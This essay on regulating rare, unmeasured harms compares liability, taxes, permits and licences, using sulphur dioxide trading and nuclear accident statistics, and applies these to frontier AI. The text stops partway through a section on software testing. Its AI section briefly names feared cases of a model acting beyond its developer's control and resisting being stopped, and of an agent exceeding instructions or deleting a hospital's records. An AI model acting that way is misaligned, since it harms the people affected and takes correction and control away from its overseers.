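# Regulating activities whose harms are rare, unobserved and of unknown probability, with application to frontier AI

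## What makes a rare, unobserved harm hard to regulate?

Governments control dangerous activities mainly by setting rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, such as licences and safety standards, and by letting victims collect damages afterwards. Both methods have long been used in nuclear power, medicines, aviation and oil drilling, and lawmakers now have to decide how much of either would work for the most capable AI models. The answer depends largely on what a regulator can find out. Two imaginary plants in the same valley illustrate the difficulty.

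Suppose one plant emits a tonne of a pollutant every day, which a meter in the chimney records, and each tonne does $50 of damage. The plant does about $18,000 of harm a year. A second plant emits nothing, but it stores a chemical that may one day explode, and an explosion would do $1 billion of damage to the town below. Two competent engineers could study the same drawings and disagree about the probability of an explosion. If one estimates 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $1 million a year. If the other estimates 1 in 100,000, it is $10,000. The second plant is therefore either about fifty times worse than the first or about half as bad, and nothing that happens there on an ordinary working day will show which.

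*Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy* (Segerson, 1986) makes the same physical distinction between continuous, intentional emissions and pollution from accidental spills and releases, such as a leak from a landfill into groundwater. For a regulator, though, the plants differ in three separate ways, and these differences do not always occur together.

One difficulty is that the second plant produces nothing that can be counted to measure the harm. The first plant has a meter, or something close to one, that counts tonnes, though somebody still has to estimate the damage each tonne does.

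A regulator may also lack a record of how often the harm occurs. Car crashes, by contrast, are so common that an insurer can forecast next year's total fairly well, even though nobody can directly measure how much danger a passing car creates.

The third gap is the lack of a probability that informed people agree on. They can agree on one without any history of accidents, for example when engineers have tested thousands of identical valves to destruction in a laboratory. They can also lack one despite a history of accidents, if the technology has changed so much that the old accidents are a poor guide. The second plant has all three gaps, and several years without an accident narrow them less than its owner might hope.

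A harm can be unobserved because it has not happened, as with the explosion, or because it has already happened and nobody has noticed it or can say what caused it. Asbestos is a familiar example of the second kind. Workers breathed the fibres for years before they fell ill, and a lung cancer does not show which factory caused it. In both situations, the regulator has no usable record of the harm.

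### The legal and economic terms

Each plant creates an *externality*, a harm or risk that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and aren't compensated, such as soot on a neighbour's washing. The second plant creates one even in years when nothing explodes, because the townspeople still bear the risk.

An *ex ante control* applies before any harm occurs, and whether or not it ever does, such as a rule on how thick the walls of a storage tank must be. An *ex post control* applies only after harm has occurred. The main example is the duty to pay damages, as when a plant's owner must pay for the harm caused by an explosion. American environmental policy relied mostly on the courts, and so on ex post control, until the 1970s, when, as Segerson recounts, growing public concern led to an extensive system of regulation.

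A pollution tax is an ex ante measure, even though it takes the form of a payment, as a damages award does. The Harvard legal economist Shavell (1983) explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* why the distinction matters. An authority has to set the tax before the damage occurs, so it has to guess how large the damage will be, while a court can wait and observe it.

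A *licence* is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the medicines agency has approved it.

Liability comes in two basic forms. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, as when a driver hits a parked car while reading a message. Negligence is the dominant rule in *liability for accidents*, according to Shavell (2008), and the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

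A court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm, but under negligence it must also determine how much care the injurer took and how much would have been right. Economists define the right amount as the spending on care, *x*, that minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending and *h* is the harm if the accident happens. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

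For the second plant, the formula's answer depends on which engineer's estimate is used. If a better cooling system cost $200,000 a year and halved the chance of an explosion, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year on the first engineer's estimate, and the owner would be careless not to buy it. On the second engineer's estimate, it would prevent only $5,000 a year, and buying it would be a waste. A judge needs *p(x)* to decide what counts as reasonable care, and an official needs it to write a safety standard.

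This problem is called *ambiguity*, meaning that the probability of a bad outcome is itself uncertain. A fair die carries only risk, because its odds are known, but a die that somebody may have loaded also carries ambiguity.

### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide when a society should rely on liability and when on safety regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His 1983 paper, a mathematical companion, sets out whether each factor favors liability or regulation.

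When the people running a risk understand it better than any official could, that is a reason to use liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them. Shavell's example is a man whose tree hits his neighbour's garage when he cuts it down. No authority could know much about that particular tree. There is more reason to regulate when the relevant facts are common knowledge, as with driving fast past a school, or when understanding them takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency has and a firm may not.

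A regulator that cannot tell how much harm each party would do has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and the best single standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Parties that would do less than $55,000 of harm then spend too much on precautions, and those that would do more spend too little. Regulators may also be able to observe only part of what matters. Segerson notes that an inspector at a hazardous waste landfill can easily check the site's design but not how carefully the staff handle the waste each day.

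This first consideration, who knows more, is less helpful when nobody knows enough. In the basic version of Shavell's model, everyone knows how spending on care changes the chance of an accident, and the regulator is ignorant only of how much harm each party would do. In an extended version, the party knows one component of the harm and the regulator knows another, so together they would have the whole answer. At the second plant, the owner may know the tanks and the inspector may know the chemistry, but even after they share everything they know, their estimates of the risk could still differ by a factor of a hundred.

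One reason to regulate is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A company with $50 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage its plant does to the town. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*, and the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful. A safety standard applies regardless of the company's assets. Shavell lists hotel fires, collapsing dams, explosions, nuclear accidents and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects as harms that can easily exceed the assets of whoever caused them. The problem comes from the size of the harm relative to the company's assets, not its rarity, since a common accident can also ruin a small firm.

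The chance that injurers will escape a lawsuit is another reason to regulate. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, they may fall ill only decades later, or the damage may be so widely spread that no single person finds it worth suing over. Even when victims can identify the injurer, many never sue. Rose-Ackerman, in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, cites research finding that only one in ten injuries from medical malpractice leads to a lawsuit.

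Blame, however, is harder to prove for the first plant than for the second. If the second plant explodes, everybody will know where the explosion came from, but victims will have difficulty collecting compensation. The first plant could easily pay for the $18,000 of damage it causes each year, but a neighbour with worsening asthma would struggle to prove that its chimney was the cause. A harm that is easy to measure in total can therefore still be hard to address through lawsuits.

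Administrative cost, by contrast, favours liability. Inspectors have to visit every plant, including those that will never explode, whereas courts act only after someone is harmed. Shavell (2012) argues that courts can examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do because they examine it much less often. Rose-Ackerman concludes that lawsuits may be the more effective control for very low-probability events, since they may be cheaper to administer.

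The point is fair but narrow, because the saving depends on lawsuits being rare. Lawsuits themselves are expensive. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Rose-Ackerman also treats companies being too poor to pay for the harm they cause as a reason for statutory regulation. A very unlikely and very large harm therefore fits both her case for liability and her case for regulation.

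Fairly small differences can determine whether liability or regulation works better. In Shavell's 1983 example, which leaves out administrative costs, liability does better than the uniform standard when each party has $70,000 in assets and faces a 65% chance of suit. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, the standard does better. Shavell thinks actual practice roughly follows the four considerations. Courts handle most ordinary accidents, agencies heavily regulate health and environmental hazards, and many risky activities face both kinds of control. He calls the match very approximate, since interest groups also influence what gets regulated.

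### What frontier AI developers do, and the harms people fear

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, the company runs vast amounts of text, code and images through a program on many thousands of specialised chips, until the program becomes good at producing such material itself. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, tests it, and offers it to customers. Many of these models also work as agents, which means that a user sets a goal and the model writes and runs code, searches the web and operates other software with little supervision. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, so even the developer has to discover many of them by testing.

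Most use of these systems is as uneventful as a normal day at the second plant. People fear a small number of very bad outcomes. A model might give someone with bad intentions the expert help needed to make or spread a biological weapon. It might find and exploit software weaknesses quickly enough to support a large cyberattack, such as one on hospitals or a power grid. Or it might act outside its developer's control, taking steps that nobody authorised and, in the worst version, resisting attempts to stop it.

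All three kinds of information are missing for the catastrophic forms of these harms. A regulator can count chips, users or hours of training, but none of these approximates harm even roughly, as tonnes of pollutant do. Two models trained with the same computing power may differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer, but they measure what a model can do under test conditions, and the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the rest of the world defends itself.

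Smaller cyberattacks involving AI do happen, as do cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions, so there are some incidents to count. But there is no series of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate, and it is far from clear how to estimate the chance of a very large incident from the number of small ones. Developers also replace their models so quickly that a record of one generation may not describe the next.

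Researchers do not agree on how probable a catastrophic loss of control over AI is. Some regard it as one of the most serious dangers of the coming years, while others with comparable credentials regard it as close to fantasy. They disagree about how AI systems will behave once they become more capable and how much warning people will get, and they have no equivalent of the shared drawings that engineers can use when they disagree about a design.

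## How do controls work when the harm can be measured?

A regulator that can measure pollution may tax it, limit it or let the victims sue, and in a simple case each method has the same result. Suppose a firm emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and each tonne does $40 of harm to people downwind. The firm makes the easiest cuts first, so the first tonne costs $2 to remove, the second $4 and the *a*-th 2*a* dollars. The twentieth tonne costs $40 to remove, which equals the harm it would do, and the twenty-first costs $42. The firm should therefore cut 20 tonnes and emit the other 80.

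A tax of $40 a tonne leads the firm to cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 80. The firm keeps cutting as long as removing another tonne costs no more than the tax, and it pays $3,200 on the remaining 80 tonnes. A permit for 80 tonnes forces the same cut, but the firm keeps the $3,200.

The regulator needs to know only the harm per tonne to set the tax, but it must also know the firm's costs to set the permit. The tax has this advantage only because every tonne in the example does the same harm. If the harm per tonne rose with total emissions, the right tax would also depend on the firm's costs, because they affect how much it emits. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, rejects the common argument that prices need less information, writing that in principle a planner needs the same knowledge to set the right price as the right quantity.

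Strict liability also leads the firm to cut 20 tonnes if every victim can prove where the harm came from, since the firm then expects to pay $40 in damages for each tonne it emits. If only half the victims can prove it, the firm expects to pay $20 a tonne and stops after cutting 10 tonnes. Removing the next 10 tonnes would have cost $310 and prevented $400 of harm.

The standard correction, given by Shavell, is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If that probability is one half, a victim who proves her case would collect twice her loss, and the firm would again face an expected $40 a tonne. The correction works only if the court knows the probability, so the court needs some idea of how many victims never came forward.

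### When the regulator does not know the firm's costs

Weitzman's main result concerns a regulator that has to choose a tax or a permit before it knows what cuts will cost, and then has to live with the choice for some time. The firm learns its true costs and responds. A tax fixes what the firm pays for an extra tonne and leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while a permit fixes the cut and leaves its cost uncertain. Either will usually turn out somewhat wrong. Weitzman calculates which will be less wrong on average:

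Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of the price over the quantity, in dollars. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the firm cuts more. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, the harm avoided by cutting one more tonne. It is zero or negative because further cuts usually do less good. The formula is exact when both slopes are constant and approximate otherwise.

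In the example C″ is 2, since each tonne costs $2 more to cut than the one before, and B″ is zero, since every tonne does $40 of harm. If the firm's marginal cost is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower than the regulator expected, σ² is 100. Under the permit the firm cuts 20 tonnes in either case. Under the tax it cuts 15 tonnes if cutting is expensive and 25 if it is cheap. Those are the amounts society would want, and Δ is $25 a year in favour of the tax.

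Now suppose the harm from each extra tonne rises quickly with emissions. At 80 tonnes an extra tonne still does $40 of harm, but at 85 it does $70 and at 75 only $10. B″ is then −6, and Δ is −$50. When its costs are high, the taxed firm still cuts only 15 tonnes, even though an extra tonne now does $70 of harm at that level of emissions. The permit works better here because it doesn't let emissions rise that far.

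A price works better than a fixed quantity when the cost of each further cut rises faster than its benefit falls, and a fixed quantity works better when the benefit falls faster. Weitzman's examples of benefits that change steeply include pollution at the level that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that will fail without a certain number of aircraft, so ordering the flights is safer than offering a price and seeing how many pilots turn up. For carbon dioxide, the benefit of each further cut falls slowly. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from the whole stock of gas in the atmosphere, to which five or ten years of emissions add little. Each tonne emitted in that period therefore does about the same harm, and most papers in this literature favour a tax.

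The regulator's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it makes a tax and a permit worse by the same amount, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about cost. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If cuts in emissions tend to be most valuable when they are most expensive, that favors the permit, because a taxed firm would cut less at those times. Both instruments require someone to measure what the firm emits.

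### Sulphur dioxide trading in the United States

In 1990 Congress combined a price on pollution with a limit on its quantity by creating a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain that came mostly from coal-fired power stations. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the programme, which covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995. From 2000 the programme limited about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled one in the continental United States, to a total of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government gave the plants permits, called allowances, mostly free of charge. Each allowance authorises its holder to emit up to one ton (eCFR, the online code of federal regulations).

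A plant that could cut emissions cheaply sold its spare allowances to one that could not, or saved them for later years. Total allowed emissions stayed fixed, and the cuts happened where they cost least.

The programme depends on instruments in the smokestack. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires most generating units to monitor their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously, then deducts one allowance from the plant's account for each ton emitted. A plant without enough allowances owes a penalty for every excess ton, without EPA having to demand it. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per ton and tied it to inflation, and EPA (2025) put it at $5,200 for 2026. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015), the plant also forfeits allowances to make up for the excess, so it cannot break the cap just by paying the penalty.

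Schmalensee and Stavins report that compliance was nearly 100%. Buying an allowance normally cost much less than paying the penalty. An allowance cost $273 in EPA's 2004 auction, though the price passed $1,200 the next year. Power plants' emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired electricity generation rose 25%. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007. The studies they review estimate that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than more prescriptive rules would have. The range is wide because the studies compare the programme with different alternatives over different periods.

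Trading accounts for only part of the reduction. Railway deregulation had already made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal east from Wyoming and Montana, and emissions at the affected plants were falling before the programme began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the allowances.

The market later collapsed. A federal court struck down a successor scheme in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules restricted trade between states and forced many plants to cut emissions whether or not they held allowances. In EPA's *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction*, the lowest successful bid was 56 cents. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) puts 2022 emissions at 852,000 tons, 93% below 1995. An allowance that costs less than a dollar can explain very little of the later part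 of that fall. The programme still exists, and EPA (2026) scheduled its thirty-fourth annual auction for March 2026.

Without the stack monitors, each part of this would fail. EPA would not know how many allowances to deduct or how many tons to penalise. A plant would have little reason to buy an allowance if it could report fewer tons instead, so allowances would have no price. People outside the industry could not check the results either. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, used the plants' readings to show that sulphur dioxide from coal-fired plants rose by 18% in 2025, from 597,000 to 705,000 tons.

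Meters sometimes break down. One Texas plant's recorded emissions almost quadrupled that year, and its owner told Reilly that the figure was too high because of a fault in the monitoring system and EPA's rules for filling gaps in the data. If the owner is right, the plant had to give up allowances for pollution it didn't emit. That is safer than undercounting, because a plant that could emit without using allowances whenever its monitor failed would have little reason to repair the monitor quickly.

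A regulator that can measure the quantity causing a harm can misjudge the harm for years and still have something useful to adjust. Monitors measured sulphur dioxide emissions in tons, but Congress badly misjudged how much harm each ton did. It wanted to save forests and lakes, and some studies at the time expected benefits roughly equal to the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion in benefits a year against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits come from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. By those figures the cap was probably much too loose. But the programme still reduced the harm to health, which nobody had planned for, because the same emissions caused it. A legislature that learned the true damage could in principle have tightened the cap, though the 1990 law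 gave EPA no power to do so.

### Removing the meter

Suppose the firm with 100 tonnes stops using a chimney and its waste seeps into the ground instead, in amounts nobody can measure. The regulator cannot calculate the tax, because it does not know how many tonnes to multiply by $40. It cannot enforce the 80-tonne permit either, because an inspector cannot tell 80 tonnes from 100.

A government could instead tax the harm it expects. For the chemical plant in the valley, the annual bill would be a hundred times higher under one engineer's estimate than under the other's. The tax would also give the owner no reason to install a better cooling system unless the tax office could work out how much the system lowered the probability of an accident and reduce the bill accordingly. A flat annual charge might persuade a few owners to close their plants, but it would not make the remaining ones safer.

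A licence has to prescribe precautions instead of results. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where measuring how much pollutant seeps into the ground would be difficult or impossible, but checking whether the mine has adopted a given anti-pollution technology is fairly easy. The firm then loses the freedom to find a cheaper way. In the first phase of the sulphur dioxide programme, just over half of the units mainly switched to or blended in low-sulphur coal, and they accounted for 59% of the reductions. Only about a tenth fitted scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, and they accounted for 28%. A rule requiring scrubbers everywhere might have ruled out relying on low-sulphur coal instead.

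Liability can work without continuous measurement of harm, but a court can act only after an accident. The owner of a chemical plant may take care before then for fear of a lawsuit, but outsiders cannot tell from the plant's record whether the owner is doing so.

### Could training compute stand in for the meter?

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to a tonne is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this number or can estimate it well from how many chips they ran and for how long. Legislators already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The main threshold in force in the United States is in a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier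 Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The act's fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Both laws use training compute to decide which developers have other obligations, and neither taxes or caps it. Compute works fairly well for this purpose. Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute can generally do more, and a regulator would waste its effort inspecting thousands of small ones. Weitzman mentions that a pass-or-fail test may be cheap where continuous measurement is expensive, and a compute threshold is such a test. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the European law lets a developer above it argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the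 Commission designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

A compute tax would require a much closer link between compute and risk, because every extra operation would have to represent some amount of extra risk. If Congress had taxed coal instead of sulphur dioxide, power companies would have burned less coal but had no reason to buy the low-sulphur kind or fit a scrubber, and those two methods produced most of the early reductions. A compute tax has the same fault. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and guarded it well against theft, would pay as much per operation as one that did neither. It might pay more in total, since safety training also uses compute.

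Training compute also doesn't account for much of what happens after training. A user can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it some of the large one's abilities using a fraction of the compute. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download and modify also creates a different risk from keeping it private, even though the training compute is the same.

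The argument for a cap is stronger. If the danger rises abruptly once models reach a certain level of ability, Weitzman's formula favours a fixed limit over a price, which a rich company might decide to pay. But the limit would apply to compute, while the danger depends on ability, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every year, then in a little over three years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to reach abilities that take 10²⁶ today. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold ability constant, without knowing where the dangerous level lies. A compute cap could still slow development, which somebody who thinks the danger is close may want. But the sulphur dioxide cap limited the harmful substance itself and left firms to find the cheapest way of complying, and a compute cap could not do that.

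### Is AI harm easier to trace than carbon?

The law professor Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than a tax does. A tax suits carbon dioxide, he argues, because a tonne's contribution to climate risk is relatively clear, while nobody can trace a particular flood or heatwave to a particular emission. He thinks the reverse is true of AI. An outsider can hardly tell how much risk a developer's decision adds, which makes the risk difficult to tax, but Weil expects the harms to be "more concentrated and traceable" to particular systems and the people who built and deployed them. He therefore wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, with punitive damages in smaller cases to account for catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.

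This argument is convincing about the tax, for the reasons that make compute a poor tax base. Its claim about traceability is a prediction, and it holds better for some harms than for others.

Harm is easiest to attribute when an AI system causes it directly while working for a known customer. If a company's AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital knows which agent had access, and the developer or the customer may have a log of every command it ran. The list of possible defendants is also short because few companies train frontier models, whereas almost everyone emits some carbon.

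Misuse is harder to trace. Suppose a terrorist releases a virus after months of asking questions of several AI models, reading scientific papers and talking to a chemist. Investigators might never identify the terrorist. Even if they did, and recovered the conversations, a victim's family would still have to show that one model's answers made a difference that the papers and the chemist did not. An epidemic's victims would also be spread over many countries. A cyberattacker has good reason to hide which tools he used, and if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer has no log of what he did with it.

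In the example of the firm with 100 tonnes of pollution, the firm cut only half as much when half of the victims sued successfully as when all of them did. Similarly, if victims could trace only one in ten harms from misuse to the model that contributed to them, a developer would expect to pay ten cents for each dollar of harm, even if it had unlimited money. Shavell's correction would then multiply damages by ten. But to know that ten was the right multiplier, a court would need a record of how often such cases go unsolved, and courts have no such record for catastrophic misuse.

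Shavell also observes that liability has an advantage when victims can readily see how the harm happened, because they bring that information to court themselves. For example, a person whose neighbour's tree falls on her garage can describe what happened. Victims of an AI-assisted attack mostly lack such information, since any evidence is in the records of the developer, the customer or the attacker.

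Weil concedes that AI harms are not perfectly traceable, so liability cannot cover all of them. He thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if it published a model and a terrorist used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But suppose Chinese laboratories learn from the published model and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI then releases a system that does harm. Weil accepts that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, even though its decision to publish contributed to it. He suggests that governments may need to regulate the publication of such models directly.

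## What do years without an accident prove?

Suppose a chemical plant has run for 30 years without an explosion. How much this proves about its safety depends on how often a dangerous plant would also run that long without one.

Let *p* be the chance of an explosion in any one year, and assume that it stays constant and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* years without an explosion is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 20%, the plant would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of getting through 30 years, so the record all but rules that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of *p* for which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

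(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the line falls at

p ≈ 3/n

According to the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate after *n* independent trials with no accident is about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Thirty clean years cannot rule out a 10% chance of an explosion each year, and 300 cannot rule out 1%. To show that the annual chance is below 1 in 10,000, the plant would have to run for about 30,000 years without an explosion.

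An industry can shorten the wait by pooling its experience, since 1,000 plants build up 30,000 plant-years in three decades. But pooling is valid only if the plants are similar and an accident at one doesn't make an accident at another more likely.

### How the starting belief affects the estimate

The rule of three gives the highest accident rate that fits the record, which is usually far from anyone's best estimate. For a best estimate, a Bayesian statistician starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible rate before seeing the record, and revises it according to how likely the record would be at each rate.

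Suppose the town thinks the two engineers are equally likely to be right. The chance of 30 years without an explosion is 97% if the first is right that the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and 99.97% if the second is right that it is 1 in 100,000. Both engineers expected the clean record, so it hardly helps the town choose between them. The probability that the first is right falls from 50% to 49.3%, and the expected harm falls from $505,000 a year to about $498,000. After 300 clean years, the first engineer would still have a 43% chance of being right. It would take 3,000 clean years to bring that down to 5%.

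The town could also spread its belief over every accident rate from zero to one. A common method uses two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of imaginary earlier years with and without an accident, respectively. After *n* years without an accident, the estimated rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Setting both numbers to 1 initially treats all rates as equally likely, as the mathematician Laplace did in the eighteenth century, and gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2).

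| Starting belief | Estimate with no record | After 300 clean years | After 30,000 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 302 | 1 in 30,002 |
| More weight on very low and very high rates (a = ½, b = ½) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 602 | 1 in 60,002 |
| Confidence in the design, worth 10,000 years (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,300 | 1 in 40,000 |

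After 300 years without an accident, the highest estimate is 34 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the starting beliefs. After 30,000 years, the highest is only twice the lowest. An owner who has operated for a few decades without an accident and puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 is therefore relying almost entirely on engineering studies, and the town should ask how good those studies are.

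### Nuclear predictions and the accident record

Nuclear engineers have produced the most detailed studies of this kind. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and work out which safety systems would have to fail for the reactor's core to overheat. They estimate the probability of each combination and add up the results. The total is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

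The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of reactor risk, estimated that a core meltdown would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The physicist Norman Rasmussen directed the study for the US government. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one meltdown.

Five large power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate Rasmussen predicted. If his rate were right and the accidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting them as one leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is 8%. Many Western engineers also leave out Chernobyl, because no Western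 country built power reactors of that design. That leaves two, and the chance of two or more is 26%, so they are little evidence against the prediction.

Other people would add partial fuel melts at smaller or older reactors to the list, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The physicist Suvrat Raju concluded in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record rules out the industry's predictions with high confidence, even after allowing for differences in safety between periods and regions.

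Defenders of the predictions reply that operators improved their plants after each accident, so the old accidents exaggerate today's risk. They have a point, but anyone who excludes the old accidents must also exclude the accident-free years from the same period. Reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times Rasmussen's prediction.

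The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, who studied American plants. Many assessments leave out some causes of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, keeps a risk model of each plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency finished adding earthquakes to these models only in 2017, and most of them still omit fires and floods inside the plant. A regulator who treats a frequency that leaves out floods as the probability of a meltdown from all causes will underestimate the risk.

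### Learning from near misses

A count of accidents leaves out most of what happens at a plant. A reactor that ran smoothly all year and one where only a single valve prevented an accident both add one accident-free year. In 1978 a committee reviewing Rasmussen's study urged the NRC to analyse such near misses, and after Three Mile Island the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so.

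The programme starts with reports that plants have to file when certain equipment fails or the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Idaho National Laboratory reads 100 to 200 of them a year for the NRC and screens out about 85%. An NRC analyst then assesses the rest using simple worst-case assumptions, which is often enough to show that an event was minor.

For the events that remain, the analyst changes the plant's risk model to match what happened. The analyst sets the failure probability to 1 for equipment that failed, but generally keeps the usual probability for equipment that worked, because it might have failed that day too. The analyst also considers whether the operators could have repaired something in time. The model then gives the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core.

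Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside electricity, which it needs to run its cooling pumps. The plant has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators will not restore power before the core overheats. With both generators available, the probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 4,000. If one is out for repair when the storm hits, the probability is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. In 1996, the Catawba plant in South Carolina similarly lost its outside power while one generator was unavailable. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 1 in 500.

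A generator may also be broken for weeks while no storm comes. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. If the generator failed its monthly test, the analyst may count that time from the last test it passed. A second analyst checks each result. When an event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment before the NRC settles the figure.

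The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally calls an event a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. The worst near miss on its list is a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started by using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. The next worst is a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, at 30%.

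The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had seven significant precursors between 1977 and 2002, but it would count as a success in any tally of accidents because it has never had a meltdown. One precursor occurred in September 1977, when a pressure relief valve stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core melted. Nobody had yet calculated how dangerous the Davis-Besse event was, because the precursor programme did not exist.

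Adding the probabilities gives a rough estimate of the accident rate without waiting for accidents. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone add up to 0.7 of a core-damage accident, in a decade when American reactors ran for roughly 400 reactor-years. That is about 1 in 570 per reactor-year, or 35 times Rasmussen's figure. But the total depends heavily on how an analyst judges the operators' ability to improvise. At Browns Ferry, operators cooled the reactor partly with pumps normally used for other jobs, and the analyst has to estimate how likely that was to work.

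The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. The agency found no statistically significant rise in any category and concluded that its oversight remains effective.

The fall in numbers is reassuring about small faults, but the absence of a trend in large ones proves much less. Two events in the decade, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74 precursors. With only two events, the true rate of such events could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per decade, so it could have doubled without anyone being able to tell. Precursors give a regulator many more events to study than accidents do, but the most informative ones are still rare.

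### Why more testing does not settle the matter

Computer scientists faced the same problem when aircraft makers began using software to control the flight surfaces. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of such a system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it encounters a situation its programmers handled wrongly, and it may run for years before that happens.

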